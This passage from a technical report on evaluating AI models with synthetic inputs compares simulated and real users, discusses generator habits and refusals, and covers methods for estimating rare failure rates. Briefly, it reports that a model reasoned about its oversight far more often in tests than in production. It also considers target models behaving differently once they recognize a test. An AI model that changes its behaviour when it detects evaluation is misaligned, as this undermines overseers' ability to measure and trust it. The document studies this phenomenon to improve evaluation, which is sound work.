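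The researchers also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, to find out how small the divergence could be. The table gives this floor and the results for six simulators. The last column shows the JS for coding when the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions.

| Source of the user's messages | JS, coding | JS, writing | JS, coding, raw text |
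|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.059 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained as a user) | 0.247 | 0.531 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 | 0.054 |
| UserLM-8b (trained as a user) | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.170 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.149 |

For coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another. The distance between real users is close to what chance alone would produce. Two samples of n conversations from the same distribution over k clusters have an expected Jensen-Shannon divergence of roughly (k − 1)/(4n), which is about 0.025 here. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but it had been trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data.

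Comparing raw text hides most of the gap on coding, where most simulators scored below 0.08. The simulator and the real user had the same goal, so their conversations share many words and probably fall in the same clusters however differently the two behave. Using raw text also changes the ranking, making Claude Haiku 4.5 look the most realistic of the six and UserLM-8b the least. On writing, the gap is still visible in raw text, at about 0.28 to 0.43. Good overlap between directly embedded prompts may therefore show little more than that the topics match.

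The results also differed by facet. For coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly close to real users in how it made requests (0.126) but not in communication style (0.550), where UserLM-8b did better (0.356). Mehri and colleagues also looked for words typical of clusters that were mostly real or mostly simulated. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce users' terse, transactional messages and blunt commands, and it added enthusiasm that real users didn't show, with frequent thanks, greetings and farewells. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the JS for coding only to 0.226, and many of the simulators behaved similarly.

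A simple classifier trained on the embedded descriptions told real users from simulated ones 90.9 to 99.6 percent of the time, which agrees with the cluster results. The rankings also changed little when the researchers varied the embedding model, the clustering method or the number of clusters. To check the clusters, fifteen graduate students each saw 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This supports the claim that the clusters are meaningful, but the students didn't judge whether the simulated users were realistic.

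There are two reasons to treat the numbers with caution. First, the real users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a much newer Qwen model. People behave differently with a better assistant, so part of the gap may come from the assistants, and the real-against-real floor does not include this effect. Second, the KL values seem too low. By the formulas above, JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the KL values of 0.261 and 0.265 would allow a JS of at most 0.13, but the reported JS is 0.248. The KL values are probably low because of smoothing, which adds a small amount to every cluster so that none is empty. Mehri and colleagues say they applied it to the KL measures. An evaluator comparing a new generator with these results should rely on the JS.

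### Asking a model or a person

Evaluators can also ask a model whether each input looks real. Unlike the realism win rate, which requires pairs of transcripts, this kind of detection needs only one transcript at a time. In the test by Williams and colleagues described earlier, the detectors were separate copies of GPT-5.2 that read complete transcripts. They flagged at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every kind of traditional evaluation, public or private, but only 5.38 percent of those from production. On a balanced mixture of the two, this corresponds to an accuracy of at least

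½ + ½ × (0.989 − 0.0538) ≈ 96.8 percent

The 5.38 percent false positive rate is the baseline for any synthetic set. Many of these false positives involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments, so a realistic synthetic set should contain some inputs that look like tests. Williams and colleagues also found that the model reasoned about how it was being overseen at rates of 0.84 to 76 percent in the traditional evaluations, compared with 0.12 percent in production.

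People and language models don't always agree on which prompts look real. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had three people and three models rank political prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them. Each set contained one prompt from real chat logs, one built from a fixed template, and one written by Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often each kind ranked first, with ties allowed.

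| Judges | Real | Written by a model | Templated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| Models | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |

The models separated templated prompts from the rest much more sharply than the people did, and they agreed with one another far more. When the user was sharing or asking for an opinion, the models ranked the model-written prompt first 58.6 percent of the time and the real one 25.7 percent, whereas the people preferred the real one. Models have probably been trained on many benchmarks and may detect regular phrasing that people overlook. They may also rate writing like their own as natural.

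Surface cues can mislead a model as well. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a language model rated, out of 100, how likely answers were to be AI-generated rather than written by students. For short factual answers, the average score was 74.1 for real students' answers, 68.6 for ordinary generated answers, and only 51.7 for generated answers with deliberate errors such as "becoz". An evaluator who keeps revising prompts until such a model rates the outputs as human could end up with a test set that is full of typos but otherwise no more realistic.

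If the target model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, the verdict that matters is the model's, even if the inputs convince every human reader. If the concern is whether the inputs represent real traffic, neither the model's verdict nor the readers' is enough, because judging inputs one at a time cannot reveal what the set lacks. Among Chalkidis's prompts, people could identify the purpose of the model-written ones much more reliably (a score of 0.82) than that of the real ones (0.49). Each model-written prompt may look genuine, but a set in which nearly every request is clear lacks the confused requests that real users write.

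### Why a good match says little about the tail

All of these checks give common inputs most of the weight. Suppose a generator reproduces real traffic perfectly except that it omits one kind of conversation, which makes up 0.1 percent of the total. The best possible classifier labels that kind real and everything else synthetic. On a balanced mixture, it is right about all the synthetic inputs and about 0.1 percent of the real ones, so its accuracy is

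½ × 1 + ½ × 0.001 = 50.05 percent

The best possible accuracy for a classifier that distinguishes synthetic inputs from real traffic is ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Leaving out a share s of traffic gives a TV of s.

An evaluator would need about 6 million test inputs, half of them real, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent level, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test. That assumes the classifier can already recognize the missing kind of conversation. In practice it has to learn to do so from the training set, and 5,000 real conversations would contain about five examples.

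Cluster divergences are no better at detecting the omission. Even if the missing kind of conversation has its own cluster, leaving it out produces a JS divergence of about 0.00035. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, chance alone contributed about 0.025, some 70 times as much. Forward KL is more sensitive because it becomes infinite when a cluster has real conversations but no synthetic ones. However, small clusters sometimes have no synthetic conversations by chance, and the smoothing that evaluators add to deal with this removes most of the sensitivity.

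Like the small groups that privacy filters discard, the missing 0.1 percent could still produce many failures a day on a large service, and a synthetic set that passes every test above would show none of those failures. Conversely, a classifier may recognize a synthetic set almost perfectly by its politeness, but the estimate could still be sound if the set covers every dangerous situation and politeness has no effect on the failure.

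### Checking rare strata separately

The remedy is to repeat the comparison within each rare stratum, a defined part of the input space that the evaluator samples and scores separately. For example, a kind of input missing from the synthetic set might make up 0.1 percent of all traffic but a third of the stratum of conversations about overdoses. Within that stratum, the best possible classifier would tell real from synthetic inputs with 67 percent accuracy, instead of 50.05 percent across all traffic. The evaluator has to sort real and synthetic inputs into strata by the same procedure, or the comparison will pick up differences in the sorting. With 100 strata tested at the 5 percent level, about five will fail by chance even if nothing is wrong.

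Finding enough real examples is difficult. A stratum with 0.01 percent of traffic has about 100 conversations in a sample of one million. If half go into training, the test set has 50 real inputs and 50 synthetic ones. By the same formula, the test then has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the classifier's true accuracy is about 62 percent or more. The generator could leave out nearly a quarter of what the stratum contains and still have a fair chance of passing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers accuracy-based tests unsuitable for small datasets because part of the data has to go into training. Using the classifier's probabilities helps somewhat, but the sample is still small.

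With so few examples, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence of a match. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, found no significant difference between real-world and synthetic fake citations on simple features for six of nine types. It warns that such a test can't distinguish "similar" from "insufficient data" and calls for an equivalence test on a much larger real set. In an equivalence test, the evaluator decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and the synthetic set passes only if the data rule out a larger one.

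The rule of three gives a simple check for missing behavior. The evaluator looks for a close synthetic counterpart to each real example in the stratum, where "close" might mean as similar as real examples typically are to one another. If all of 100 real examples have a counterpart, then at most about 3 percent of the stratum's real traffic lacks one, with 95 percent confidence. For a stratum with 0.01 percent of traffic, that is up to three conversations per million in total traffic. With only ten real examples, the limit is 26 percent of the stratum. The check does not show that the generator produces each kind of input at the right frequency.

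A large developer can search all its logs for more examples but will mainly find those its classifier detects, so the synthetic inputs may match the obvious cases and miss the indirect ones. Privacy rules may also limit searches of the most sensitive conversations.

Researchers sometimes compare synthetic inputs with staged examples instead of real ones. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared model-written cyberbullying conversations with a set they call authentic, in which teenagers acted out four prepared scenarios. The generated conversations preserved the broad structure, such as who takes part and who has power over whom, but distorted how aggressive each role was and how the conflict developed over time. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the models write like teenagers playing roles. For a situation that has never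 occurred, evaluators can compare only its parts with real traffic, such as by checking whether the messages are as short and unclear as those of distressed users in general.

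## Finding the generator's habits and their effect on measured failures

Synthetic inputs always differ from real ones in some way, but many of the differences don't affect failures. Evaluators therefore need to identify a generator's habits, the regular ways its prompts differ from real ones, and then find out which habits change the measured failure rate.

### Similar outputs, even from different models

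*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied repetition in language models using 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection drawn from WildChat. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. The average embedding similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, while random pairs from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

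The random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they are a weak comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The repetition is therefore real but smaller than it first seemed. It is unknown whether human responses would be less repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of them.

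They also asked 15 models for metaphors about time and labeled what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent, and the rest used many less common images. If a generator writes test prompts in the same way, a thousand prompts from one seed would mostly be variations on one situation, with some unusual ones among them. This is an inference, because both studies measured answers rather than test prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can also be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

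### Complete requests that always have an answer

Generators also write requests that are longer and clearer than real ones, and more polite, as the extra thanks from simulated users showed. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) measured how such habits affect test results for the search component of a chatbot that answers students' questions about a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and a survey of students produced 322 real ones. A typical synthetic question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", while students wrote questions such as "Timetable?"

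The scores in the table are the share of questions for which the correct page is among the top five results.

| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share without a single fixed page that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Score for always returning the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 |
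| Scores of the three search systems tested | 0.820 to 0.896 | 0.527 to 0.545 |

The synthetic questions are spread over the whole collection, while students mostly ask about a few pages. So a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scores 0.545 on the students' questions, the same as the best search system. On the synthetic questions, the search systems score far higher than such a program. An evaluator with only the synthetic set would have estimated the search systems' failure rate at 10 to 18 percent, but it was 45 to 47 percent on the students' questions.

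Giving each topic its real share of traffic would not have closed this gap. The score was lower on students' questions in six of the seven largest categories that both sets contained, so the questions differed within topics too. Reweighting also couldn't account for the 7.5 percent of students' questions about the academic calendar, because the synthetic set had none in that category. The size of the synthetic set doesn't explain the gap either. The students' set had 165 questions that could be scored, and in 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the best system's score never fell below 0.824.

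However, the students' questions came from a survey of 89 people, not from live traffic, and Kucia and Gawlik suspect that tired respondents wrote unusually short questions. Kucia and Gawlik also used only one tool with its default settings, and a careful evaluator could improve on that setup.

The generator wrote each synthetic question from documents that contained its answer. The 49 percent of students' questions without a fixed page needed live or personal information, or were too vague to match to one page. To handle these well, a chatbot would have to decline, ask for details or refer the student to a person, which the synthetic set never tested.

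A generator that writes the answer along with the question may also avoid questions it finds hard. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write test texts for translation, either alone or together with a reference translation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to supply the reference for texts it wrote in Bemba, a Zambian language, the average error score of the translations fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

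### Refusals by the generator

A generator may refuse to write the most harmful requests, or write a milder version without indicating the change. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. In one known case, the model that wrote Clio's synthetic test conversations was evasive, but Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how many harmful requests were missing.

The effect on the failure rate depends on how the target model handles those requests. Suppose a fifth of the real requests in a stratum are explicit and the rest are milder. The target fails on 4 percent of the explicit ones and 0.5 percent of the others, so the true rate is 1.2 percent. If the generator refuses to write nine out of ten explicit requests, the measured rate is

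(0.02 × 0.04 + 0.80 × 0.005) / 0.82 ≈ 0.59 percent

or about half the true rate. But explicit requests are also the easiest for a target to recognize and refuse. If it fails on only 0.1 percent of them, the true rate is 0.42 percent and the measured rate is 0.49 percent, which is slightly too high.

Evaluators should count refusals separately for each stratum, since a total over all prompts can hide a stratum that has lost most of its requests. To detect softened prompts, they can have a grader score how explicit each prompt is and compare the scores with those of real requests. They need to replace refused or softened prompts from another source, such as a generator trained to refuse less, like the one used to create AdvBench.

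### Where the habits come from

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to preference training, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of which responses are better. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar. The researchers model the reward a response y to a prompt x receives as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and π_ref is its probability under the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. If α is positive, people reward typical text for being typical. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct and checked whether the more typical response got a higher rating for helpfulness. Their estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model.

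Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the base model. The best policy under this reward and penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters, and γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. If the base model is 100 times as likely to write one prompt as another and γ is 2, the ratio after training is 100², or 10,000. Rare prompts therefore lose the largest share of their probability, and these are the prompts an evaluator of rare failures needs.

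Preference training is probably not the main cause, though. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, on a scale with a maximum of 100 percent. Variety fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8 percent after preference training. About 70 percent of the loss occurred before preference training.

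The other habits need different explanations. Training as an assistant may account for the clear and polite requests. The questions were spread evenly over Warsaw's web pages because of how the tool generates them, and they were answerable because they were written from documents. Making a generator's outputs more varied would not correct any of these habits.

### Verbalized sampling and base models

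In verbalized sampling, the evaluator asks the generator for several outputs at once, with a probability for each. The aim is to get a distribution of responses rather than only the most likely one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. In the Tulu experiment, it kept 66.8 percent of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 23.8 percent for direct requests.

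The test closest to user simulation used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, simulated people donated amounts closer to those of real participants, but still wrote more complex sentences than real participants did. Zhang and colleagues also had models write 1,000 math questions and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 36.1 percent on math tests when the questions were written with verbalized sampling and 30.6 percent when they were written with direct requests. The higher average shows that verbalized sampling produced better training questions, but it doesn't show that the questions were more realistic.

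Much of the benefit may come simply from asking for several outputs at once. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that this consistently increases variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all answers in one list did better than the original verbalized sampling prompt. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the list covered 92.4 percent of possible answers for Llama 8B and 92.8 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 89.3 and 77.6 percent for verbalized sampling.

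The stated probabilities are a model's guesses about how common a text is. They aren't measured from a product's traffic, so an evaluator can't rely on them as estimates of P(x). Likewise, when the prompt asks for outputs with a probability below 10 percent, it produces texts that are unusual by the generator's standards but that real users may send every day.

Base models avoid the loss of variety from later training, but they follow instructions less reliably. One compromise is to put some of the base model's layers back into the trained model (*Not All Layers Need Tuning*, 2026). This increased variety while keeping most answers correct, and it also helped when combined with verbalized sampling. Another option is to vary the personas systematically. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), Moon, Cho and colleagues did this and nearly doubled the spread of responses on Infinity-Chat compared with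 random personas.

Realism tests can also underrate base models. In *BARE* (2025), a discriminator was generally worse at distinguishing real data from an instruction-tuned model's data than from a base model's. The paper suggests that data is hard to identify as synthetic when the model keeps to the most common patterns, and that the discriminator may mistake unusual real examples for synthetic ones. An evaluator who chose a generator by such a test could end up with one that never writes unusual prompts.

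Higher measured variety may not mean better coverage either. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding spread more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Evaluators should therefore count the different situations in the prompts and check whether each is as common as it is in real traffic.

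### When a habit changes the failure rate

Suppose a share q of a stratum's synthetic prompts has some trait, such as politeness, compared with a share p of the real ones. If the target fails at rate e₁ on prompts with the trait and e₀ on prompts without it, and the prompts are otherwise alike, then

measured rate − true rate = (q − p) × (e₁ − e₀)

A large excess of a trait is harmless if the trait has no effect on failures. If 40 percent of synthetic prompts and 2 percent of real ones include thanks, but the target fails on 0.11 percent of prompts with thanks and 0.10 percent of the others, the error in the measured failure rate is about 0.004 percentage points. Completeness mattered far more in the earlier example of messages with missing material. The excess, q − p, was only 10 percentage points, but the target's failure rate was 4.9 points lower on complete requests, so the measured rate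 was 0.49 points too low.

Comparing the generated prompts with real traffic gives q − p. To estimate e₁ − e₀, the evaluator can remove only the trait from a sample of prompts and test both versions. A thank-you is easy to remove, but removing a detail from a request can change what counts as a good answer, so the grader has to judge each version as written. The test also works only if failures are common enough to count.

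### Synthetic prompts that raised the failure rate

In the Warsaw study, synthetic inputs made failures look too rare. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports the opposite for a different failure. Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malware under the invented names. Churilov gave five models 20,163 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and 19,806 written by a language model, all from an earlier study. He checked the recommended packages against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. The table gives the share of package mentions that were invented, with the two sets of questions from each source labeled A and B.

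| Questions | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow A | 1.52% | 2.00% | 2.03% | 2.67% | 2.68% | 2.28% |
| Stack Overflow B | 1.82% | 2.56% | 3.46% | 3.04% | 4.15% | 3.10% |
| Synthetic A | 5.37% | 4.56% | 3.79% | 5.37% | 4.97% | 4.79% |
| Synthetic B | 6.28% | 5.13% | 4.19% | 6.15% | 5.70% | 5.44% |

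The rates were higher on synthetic questions for all five models. Churilov suggests that these questions are less like the models' training data and reveal weaknesses that ordinary questions do not. He concludes that rates measured only on curated questions are lower bounds on the rate in deployment.

This conclusion holds only if real developers' requests cause at least as many inventions as Stack Overflow questions do. There is some reason to expect this, because models have probably seen many Stack Overflow questions and their answers in training, and may do better on them than on new questions. But the data contain no production rate, and they fit another explanation equally well, which is that the generator asks for obscure functions more often than developers do. In that case, the synthetic rate is too high and gives no evidence about whether the Stack Overflow rate is too low.

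The deployment rate could be below both, because many real requests ask a model to edit code whose packages the developer has already chosen. Churilov also did not test coding agents that can look packages up, which he notes could eliminate invented packages. The study shows that the rate depends on who wrote the questions, but not which source gives a rate closer to the one in deployment. Checking logs of real coding requests against the registries in the same way would show which is closer.

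### Swapping the generator

Even without logs, an evaluator can test whether a failure rate depends on the generator. The evaluator gives a second generator the same seeds, quotas and filters, then tests the same target with the same grader. Suppose the target fails on 20 of 2,000 prompts from one generator and 40 of 2,000 from the other. The standard error of the difference is about √(20 + 40) ≈ 7.7 failures, so a difference of 20 is unlikely to be chance. The evaluator should then report both rates, 1 and 2 percent, because an average would hide the disagreement. The true rate may also lie outside that range.

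If the rate stays the same, the result is harder to interpret because the two generators can share a habit, which the similarity between models in Infinity-Chat makes likely. If both always write complete requests, both can give the same rate, several times too low. The second generator should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. A base model or a few hundred prompts written by people would be a stronger test than another company's assistant model. Hired writers have habits too, though, and the car queries that Autotrader's annotators wrote were about three times as long as real ones.

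### Comparing failures common enough to measure

Evaluators with real conversations can measure the generator's effect on common failures directly by running the target on synthetic and real inputs, applying the same grader to both and dividing one failure rate by the other. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should appear about 50 times in 50,000 real ones, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about a third. Outside auditors can use public conversations such as WildChat, since forecasts from it differed from production rates by a factor of about 2.4 on average.

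A generator may overstate one kind of failure and understate another, so a single ratio of synthetic to real failure rates is not enough to correct its estimates. If the synthetic rate is 1.4 to 1.6 times the real one for ten different failures, dividing by 1.5 is a reasonable correction for similar failures, but no single correction works if the ratios run from 0.2 to 5. The ratio can also vary between models for the same failure. In Churilov's data, the ratio of synthetic to Stack Overflow rates ranges from 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the B sets to 3.5 for GPT-5.4-mini. A correction estimated on one model may therefore be wrong for another, and evaluators should repeat the comparison for each new model.

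### Checking the ranking of models

Synthetic inputs with the wrong failure rates could still show which of two models is safer. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this question for longer, because they often need only to know which system is best. They usually measure agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two tests rank all systems identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. For *SynDL* (2024), a search test collection with relevance labels from GPT-4, τ with the human-labeled original was 0.857 on one measure, so about 93 percent of pairs were in the same order. That result mainly concerns model-written labels. High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the best systems. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found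 much lower agreement on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. Those measures matter most to someone choosing between good models.

The evidence is mixed on whether synthetic queries favor search systems built on the model that wrote them. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found no clear sign of this bias with GPT-4. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, examined queries from the same kind of collection and concluded that the bias was present. They also found that systems generally scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, but that the two sets of queries still produced rankings that agreed moderately to well. They had only 18 queries from GPT-4 and 51 from people, too few to settle the question.

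For package names, the models ranked differently on the synthetic sets than on the Stack Overflow sets. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate on both Stack Overflow sets but the highest, or tied for highest, on both synthetic ones. Of the ten pairs of models, only four were in the same order on the two A sets and three on the two B sets, when chance alone would give about five. Some of the differences between models are too small to be reliable. GPT-5.4-mini is also unusual because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of all questions, and the rates cover only the packages it did mention. Without it, four of the remaining six pairs keep their order on the A sets and three on the B sets, which is still poor agreement.

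In the Warsaw study, a search system that combines two methods scored 0.896 on the synthetic questions, against 0.849 for the simpler version of the same system. On the students' questions, the combined system scored 0.527 and the simpler one 0.545, a difference of only three questions. The combined system's advantage had therefore disappeared, though the ranking was not clearly reversed. The combined system also took 1.7 times as long per question.

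### When one model family writes, answers and grades

Developers often use their own models in every role. In OpenAI's test of tool simulation, for instance, GPT-5.4 simulated the tools and judged realism, and in one comparison it was also the target. To study what can go wrong, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages with little training data, translate all the texts and grade the translations. On average across four languages, each model ranked itself first.

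They also scored the translations with an independent program to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. The table shows how many places higher each of the three models ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Writes the test only | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.124 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.239 | 0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.093 | 0.550 |

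Each model had an advantage on texts it had written, and the advantage grew when it also did the grading. This may be partly because models repeat their own phrases and handle them better than other models do. In an extreme case, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts contained pathological repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models could. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

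The languages were chosen to make the differences large, and Xu and colleagues found little model-specific phrasing in languages with plenty of training data. But they found the same bias on open-ended chat requests, and *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally do better on math and language tests they wrote themselves.

None of this work measured harmful failures, but similar errors would compound in estimates of their rate. If familiar wording halves the number of failures and a lenient grader misses half of the rest, the measured rate is a quarter of the true one. Gaps shared by the generator and the target could cause even larger errors. A generator that doesn't detect veiled references to suicide is unlikely to write them, and a target from the same family may miss them when real users make them.

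Evaluators can separate the generator's effect on the measured failure rate from the grader's by testing one target with two generators and two graders, with one model in each pair from another family. If the rate changes with the grader, people can read the responses the graders disagree on and decide which grader is right. They can't settle a difference between generators this way, because reading a prompt doesn't show how often users would send it.

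### What agreement on common failures supports

If a generator passes every check and its synthetic inputs reproduce the real rates of ten common failures, that is good evidence that the inputs contain the ordinary causes of those failures in about the right proportions. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because the situations that cause them may contribute almost nothing to the common ones. Suppose a target invents facts in 1 percent of every kind of conversation, and the generator omits a kind that makes up 0.1 percent of real traffic. The real and synthetic rates of invented facts will both be 1 percent. If the target also encourages self-harm in 1 percent of the omitted conversations and nowhere else, the real rate of that failure is one in 100,000, but the synthetic rate is zero.

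Agreement on the rate of a common failure is more informative about a rare failure when both have the same cause. A target that invents the missing options of a quiz question may also invent the dose on a label that the user forgot to attach. If synthetic inputs reproduce the rate of invented quiz options, quiz material is probably missing from them about as often as from real inputs. The evaluator still has to check that medical material is also missing about as often as in real inputs, and that the target reacts in the same way.

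Evaluators can also check whether the gap between synthetic and real rates of one kind of failure changes as the failure becomes more severe. For medication advice, they might compare the rates of missing warnings, then of slightly wrong doses, before estimating the rate of dangerous doses, which are too rare to appear in the real sample. If the synthetic rate is 1.1 times the real one for missing warnings and 1.2 times for slightly wrong doses, a similar ratio for dangerous doses is plausible. If the ratios are instead 1.1 and 4, the synthetic rate of dangerous doses could be off by much more.

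If the synthetic inputs give the wrong rate for a failure common enough to check against real data, the evaluator has no good reason to trust them for a rarer failure with the same cause.

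## Computing a failure rate and its uncertainty

An evaluator can estimate the overall failure rate from each stratum's graded responses and share of traffic. But the usual standard error leaves out two large sources of uncertainty: strata where the tests found no failures, and traffic shares that nobody measured.

### Adding up the strata

Suppose stratum k has a share wₖ of traffic, and mₖ of its nₖ tests fail. Then mₖ/nₖ estimates the stratum's failure rate rₖ, and the stratified estimate of the overall rate is

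estimate = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ / nₖ

If the tests are independent, the variances of the terms add up:

variance = Σₖ wₖ² · rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ

In the following example, each of three strata gets 2,000 tests. The last two columns give failures per 10,000 conversations over all traffic.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failures in 2,000 tests | Contribution | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common requests | 90% | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
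| Less common requests | 9.9% | 2 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| Rare situation | 0.1% | 40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The contributions add up to about 1.2 failures per 10,000 conversations. With the observed rates, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.7 per 10,000 and a 95 percent interval from zero to 2.6. This interval is far too narrow because the formula treats the failure rate for common requests as zero. By the rule of three, 2,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 15 per 10,000 in that stratum, which would contribute 13.5 per 10,000 to the overall rate.

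Adding the three upper limits in the table would not give a 95 percent limit for the total, because each has its own 5 percent risk of being too low. A simple fix is to split the 5 percent risk equally among the three limits, computing each with a risk of 1.67 percent. The limits then add up to about 22.5 per 10,000, nearly 19 times the estimate.

A tenfold error in the rare situation's share of traffic changes the estimate by less than the 13.5 failures per 10,000 that might be undetected among common requests. The estimate is 1.2 per 10,000 if the rare situation makes up 0.1 percent of traffic. If common requests make up the difference, the estimate falls to 1.0 at a share of 0.01 percent and rises to 3.0 at a share of 1 percent.

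More tests of the rare situation would hardly help, although it produced nearly all the failures. To lower the limit for common requests to 1 per 100,000, the evaluator would need about 270,000 tests of them without a failure. These requests don't have to be synthetic, because logs contain plenty to replay.

For a fixed number of tests, the variance is smallest when nₖ is proportional to wₖ · √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists an approximate version among recent methods for evaluating models on a limited budget. An evaluator who applied this rule to the observed rates would give common requests no further tests. If the evaluator instead assumes that one in 10,000 common requests fails, the rule divides 6,000 tests into about 4,400, 1,530 and 70.

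### Weighting individual inputs

A stratified estimate gives every test in a stratum the same weight. The importance-weighted estimate allows a different weight for each input. It follows from multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by Q(x):

Σₓ P(x) · e(x) = Σₓ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal distribution, so the evaluator can estimate it from n inputs drawn from Q:

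estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the target model fails on input xᵢ and 0 otherwise.

The division is valid only if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) and e(x) both are, so the test must be able to produce every input that users send and on which the model can fail. The stratified estimate requires the same within each stratum, where inputs must also occur in their real proportions. If a generator never writes a kind of conversation that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic, the estimate omits its failures, which could be as many as 10 per 10,000 conversations.

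*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* shows how well the method works when P is known. The study uses templates for school math problems, each with about 100,000 variants, and gives every variant the same probability. A model fails on a variant when most of several sampled answers are wrong. Failures were often highly concentrated. On one template, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7.

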